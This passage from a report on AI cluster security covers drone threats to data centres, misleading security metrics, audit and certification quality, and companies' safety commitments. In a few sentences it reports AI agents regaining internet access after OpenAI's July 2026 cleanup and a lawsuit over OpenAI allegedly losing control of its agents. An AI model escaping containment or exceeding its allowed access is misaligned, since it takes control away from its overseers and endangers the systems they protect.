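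Spreading computing over more sites limits what one strike can destroy. It doesn't reduce the expected loss by itself, since ten small sites that are each as likely to be hit as one big one will lose the same amount on average. But the operator is much less likely to lose everything at once, and an attacker needs more drones. Yandex already had six sites, yet within four nights it lost the use of all or part of three of them, because they were all within range. It is now opening new ones at undisclosed locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

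Dispersal and secrecy don't suit large training runs very well, because distance slows communication between accelerators and satellite images reveal a large campus. Both methods are better suited to serving finished models, which requires fewer accelerators in one place.

Hardening a site means making the building and its equipment harder to damage. The Daejeon fire shows the value of separating batteries from servers before the batteries get old. Fire walls between halls could stop one fire from destroying a whole site. Closed liquid cooling could reduce the danger from soot, and the specialists who spoke to T-invariant thought its components were better protected in a fire. These measures are also useful in peacetime, so operators can justify them without expecting a war.

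Building underground gives more protection. Oracle opened a cloud data centre about 50 metres below Jerusalem in 2021, which Reuters reported cost $319 million. Rock can stop a drone, but the site still needs power lines and a way to move heat to the surface. At a campus with hundreds of megawatts of equipment, the substations and cooling towers above ground would still be large, obvious targets. Destroying them could stop training for months, though the accelerators, which are the hardest part to replace, would probably survive.

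*In Russia, Private Companies Have Been Left to Pick Up the Tab* (Prokopenko, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes how Russian companies have had to fund their own defences against drones, while the finance ministry refuses to make the cost tax deductible. The companies argue that the state should help because they didn't choose the war and can't defend the airspace around them. A government could reply that the company chose the site and earns the profits. In the United States, a company generally may not shoot down or jam a drone, so it depends on the authorities whoever pays.

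A rough calculation can show how much protection is worth. If a $31 billion campus like Abilene had a one in 1,000 chance of being destroyed each year, the expected loss would be $31 million a year, and a defence that halved the risk would be worth up to $15.5 million a year. At a risk of one in 100, it would be worth up to $155 million a year. These figures leave out deaths and injuries, the delay to training, and partial damage. They also depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate well, which is one reason companies and governments can reasonably disagree about protection.

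Insurers have to price that probability, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that insuring these assets in the Gulf has become more expensive. Ordinary property policies often exclude war, so an operator may need separate cover. A payout can prevent bankruptcy, but it doesn't get the operator new accelerators any sooner. A company that hasn't built yet can avoid much of the expense by choosing a site farther from likely conflicts, even if land and electricity cost more there.

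## How effectiveness is measured and who checks it

Insurers can't price the risk to a cluster without knowing how well its defences work, and customers and regulators need the same information. Operators usually supply a few measures of speed and completeness. These are useful, but any of them can improve while the cluster becomes less secure.

### What the common measures miss

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
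|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | How long an incident lasts before anyone discovers it | Incidents that nobody discovers |
| Time to contain | How long it takes to stop the incident spreading | An intruder's other ways back in |
| Time to recover | How long users go without normal service | Damage that came back with the service |
| Tolerable data loss | How much recent work the operator is prepared to lose | A corrupt backup |
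| Share of time spent on useful training | How much of the cluster's time adds to the finished model | Training on wrong results, and security patches that staff put off |
| Test coverage | The share of known systems or fault paths that tests reach | Unknown paths, and whether the tests succeeded |
| Share of findings fixed and retested | How many known flaws the operator has repaired and checked | Flaws nobody looked for, and how serious the remaining ones are |

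Time to detect is easy to misread because an operator can calculate it only for incidents it discovers. Suppose ten intruders get into a cluster in one year. The operator finds six after an hour each and four after 20 days each, so its average time to detect is about eight days. It then disbands the team that searches old logs. The next year, ten more intruders get in. The operator finds six after an hour each but never finds the other four, who remain in the cluster. Its average time to detect falls to one hour, even though it now detects fewer intruders.

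*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) recommends reducing both the average time to detect incidents and the likelihood that an incident goes undetected. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An operator can track that share to see how much its monitors miss, although the share won't include incidents that people also miss.

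Fault injection and red team exercises make it possible to measure the detection rate because the testers know how many problems they caused. If they stage 20 intrusions and the staff find 14, the detection rate is 70%. The operator should report the other six as undetected, since any average taken over only the 14 detected intrusions would leave them out.

Time to contain depends on when the operator considers an incident contained. OpenAI's first cleanup of Artifactory in July 2026 appeared to have worked for about two days, until agents got back onto the internet. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a repeated failure is one incident or several. An operator that counts two incidents can report two short containment times instead of one long one.

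Actual data loss can far exceed the target. A developer that copies its checkpoints to a remote site every hour might say it can lose at most an hour of training. But if silent corruption began three days before anyone noticed, the last good copy is three days old. Losing three days of training on 16,384 accelerators at $2 an hour each costs about $2.4 million, compared with $33,000 for one hour.

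Measuring the share of time a cluster spends on useful training can give staff a reason to neglect security. Skipping a four-hour maintenance window each month raises that share by about half a percentage point but leaves firmware unpatched. The share of findings fixed can also mislead. A company that has repaired and retested 95 of 100 flaws may have left the five most dangerous unrepaired, and a company that hardly tests can score well because it has few findings to fix. Reporting unrepaired flaws by severity and age would reveal the dangerous flaws left open but not the lack of testing.

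Comparing operators is even harder. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the industry has no common vocabulary for security events such as checkpoint tampering, so even honest operators may count different things.

### How little a run of clean tests proves

A test record with no failures looks reassuring, but it proves less than most people expect. Suppose a recovery procedure has the same chance *p* of failing each time, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that 20 tests in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with such a record at 95% confidence, we set that chance to 5%:

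(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A procedure that passes all 20 tests could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%. One that fails one time in ten would pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

An operator that runs four full restore tests a year needs five years to collect 20 results, and by then it may have replaced much of the cluster. If all four tests in the first year succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 53%. It takes 59 tests without a failure to bring that limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. Full restore tests can still be worth running because a single failure reveals a problem to fix, but they can't establish a low failure rate by themselves.

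The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which they rarely are. The same engineers often run the same scenario on the same equipment. If an operator runs four scenarios five times each, and every repeat gives the same result as the first attempt, it has only four independent results and the limit goes back up to 53%.

The tests also have to resemble real emergencies. A restore test that succeeds on a Tuesday afternoon, with the specialists at work, is weak evidence that a restore would succeed at 5 a.m. on a Sunday. A trial on a few nodes wouldn't have exposed Lablup's storage problem.

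The inference is weaker still because attackers choose where to strike. Suppose a cluster has 100 possible ways in, five of them open. Testers who try 20 routes at random will miss all five about 32% of the time. Good testers don't choose at random, but they have a deadline and a list of systems they may not touch. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually find an open route. Repeated attempts are becoming affordable, since a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168.

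### Who does the checking

| Who checks | What they can examine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Internal teams | Almost everything, at any time | They work for the company they are judging |
| Customers | Their own accounts and machines, plus whatever the contract allows | They usually can't inspect the management plane |
| Certification bodies and accountancy firms | Policies, records and samples of controls | The company pays them and proposes the scope |
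| Hired testers | The systems the owners agree to | Their reports usually stay confidential |
| Independent researchers | Public systems, equipment they buy or rent, and anything a company chooses to show them | They rarely have a right of access |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | They may lack technical staff |

Internal teams do most of the testing, and no outsider could test a large cluster as often. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given the record of self-checking in other industries. They propose independent audits of leading AI developers that would cover computing hardware, information security and safety decision-making as well as models.

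Brundage and colleagues divide such audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the next level, auditors would see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Even a good audit today can therefore miss something a company is determined to hide.

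An outside checker also needs freedom to decide what to examine. Brundage and colleagues write that when companies do give outsiders confidential access, they usually do so under one-off contracts that the public can't see, and the developer can influence the scope, timing and publication of the results. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is unusual in that readers know its main restriction, which is that it did not cover OpenAI's safeguards and repairs.

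### What an ISO certificate or SOC 2 report means

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means that an outside auditor found a working system for managing security within a stated scope. The company has assessed its risks, chosen controls, assigned responsibility for them and arranged to review how well they work. The certificate doesn't mean that anyone has tried to break in, or that a training job can restart after a fire. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter audits in between.

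SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report gives the accountants' opinion on the design of a company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, which the accountants judge largely by sampling evidence. *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, from the Journal of Accountancy, describes the purpose of SOC reports as assuring customers that controls are "suitably designed and operating effectively".

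A control can operate effectively and still leave a cluster exposed. Suppose a neocloud promises to review every quarter who has access to its baseboard management controllers (BMCs). The accountants check the records of two reviews and find both in order. The control passes, even if some BMCs share a network port with customers and nobody at the neocloud has noticed.

Customers therefore have to read the SOC 2 report, including the exceptions the accountants found, the dates it covers and the controls it leaves to the customer. The law blog Workplace Privacy Report says these reports "must be interpreted, not simply collected".

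The examination itself may also be poor. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported accountants' warnings that a push for quick, high-volume reports could harm quality and objectivity. The next month, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. The whistleblower, deepdelver, claims in *Delve* that clients had to choose between adopting fake evidence and doing most of the work by hand.

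Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* notes that Delve disputes the accusations and says its reports look alike because they use standard industry templates. The allegations aren't specifically about AI clusters, and a whistleblower's account doesn't prove them. But they point to a real difficulty for customers, who see only the finished report and may be unable to tell a careful examination from a copied one. IANS warns that companies that rely on a flawed certificate may bear the legal risk.

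Accountants also check one another through peer review. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) plans to monitor more closely the reviews of firms that issue SOC 2 reports from June 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Its staff would contact reviewers early and help them decide which examinations to inspect. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

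### Whether companies have kept their commitments

The easiest Seoul commitment to check is each company's promise to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the twenty had published no framework as of November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, which fits that count.

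The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, published a newer assessment, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. It covers nine companies, seven of them Seoul signatories, and reports that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Mistral still hadn't published frameworks. It lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. These ratings are only partly independent. Anthropic's, for example, comes from its own answer to a survey.

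A published framework is also weak evidence of a cluster's security. The frameworks deal mainly with dangerous capabilities, and the Future of Life Institute finds that they sometimes lack independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The Seoul promise to invest in security is more relevant to infrastructure, but no public document can show whether a company has invested enough.

Companies' earlier voluntary commitments to the White House, made in 2023, raise the same problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their public conduct and found clear differences between the first seven to sign and the rest. A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it.

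The Chinese commitments have produced more disclosure than one might expect from the Seoul record. According to CAICT's 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, 22 companies have signed the 2024 text. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices under its six commitments, which include infrastructure security. The disclosures covered topics such as safety team structure, red-teaming methods and emergency response. However, according to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek signed the first version but was absent from the second round of commitments in July 2025.

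The 43 practices average about 2.4 per company for six commitments, so most companies left some out unless single entries covered several. CAICT describes verifying the disclosures as something the industry could do in future. The July 2025 version of the commitments, reproduced by Secrss, invites oversight from "all stakeholders" but doesn't name anyone to inspect companies. The public record therefore shows that many signatories have disclosed something, which is itself one of the commitments, but not that they carry out the regular penetration tests they promised under Commitment IV.

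Public plans for handling incidents often lack detail. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety and security frameworks of 11 developers and found that about half described a dedicated incident response system. OpenAI and Cohere mentioned response plans but gave no operational details. Amazon described security centres staffed around the clock and procedures for escalating incidents. The review covered only public documents about AI systems already in use, so a company with a vague framework may have a detailed private plan for its clusters.

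In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI reported that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body of a serious incident, although the law may require it. Anthropic's compliance framework, by contrast, provides for an incident commander, a response team and reports to the authorities within legal deadlines. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published its 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

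### How much companies should publish

Outsiders can't check vague claims, so there is a case for publishing more. "We test our recovery plan regularly" could describe a full restart of 16,000 accelerators or a meeting once a year. Brundage and colleagues add that public accounts of evaluations rarely include the exact conditions, and readers can't tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Details also help other operators, who may have the same flaw or, like OpenAI in July, have the rest of the evidence.

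The argument against disclosure is that attackers can read the same documents, using a network diagram to find targets and a list of unrepaired flaws to get in. What a company discloses can also be used against it in court. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites what the company allegedly told state officials about losing control of its agents, and other companies may decide it is safer to say less.

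The two sides disagree less about particular details. A customer would benefit from knowing that an outside firm timed a full restore at 70 minutes in May, and an intruder would learn almost nothing from it. The exact number of memory errors that triggers an alarm is far more sensitive, because someone attempting a Rowhammer attack could try to stay just below it. Companies could publish the scope, date and result of each test and the number of serious flaws still unfixed, while keeping settings and diagrams private.

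Delaying publication is another compromise, and one of the best supported by evidence. The neoclouds that SemiAnalysis audited all met its 90-day deadline, although some had left the same flaws unfixed long after they became public. The threat of publication probably helped, though there was no comparison group without a deadline.

Confidential audits allow a closer look. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give their full reports to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a summary or a redacted version. They also want each conclusion to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, since it can become misleading within days or weeks. On a cluster, a firmware update or a new way of separating customers might require another check. METR's investigation shows that outsiders can examine confidential records and publish useful findings, but there is little evidence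 yet on whether regular audits of this kind would prevent incidents.

A group of companies can also publish combined results. CAICT describes a Singapore pilot in which companies from several countries tested their AI systems under a common framework, and the organisers published shared problems and good practices. This helps other companies learn, but a customer choosing between two cloud providers needs to know which problems each one had.

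Private sharing of incident reports is the compromise outsiders know least about. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the group announced that its members had done so. The Future of Life Institute notes that the announcement gave no details of which companies had shared what, so outsiders cannot judge whether a warning from one member ever protected another.

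In China, CAICT reports that companies still lack a common platform for sharing vulnerabilities, case histories and defences, though CAICT is building a database of AI vulnerabilities. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries also collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. When an operator catches an intruder at the last barrier, or finds during a drill that its newest checkpoint won't load, other operators with the same weakness may never hear about it.
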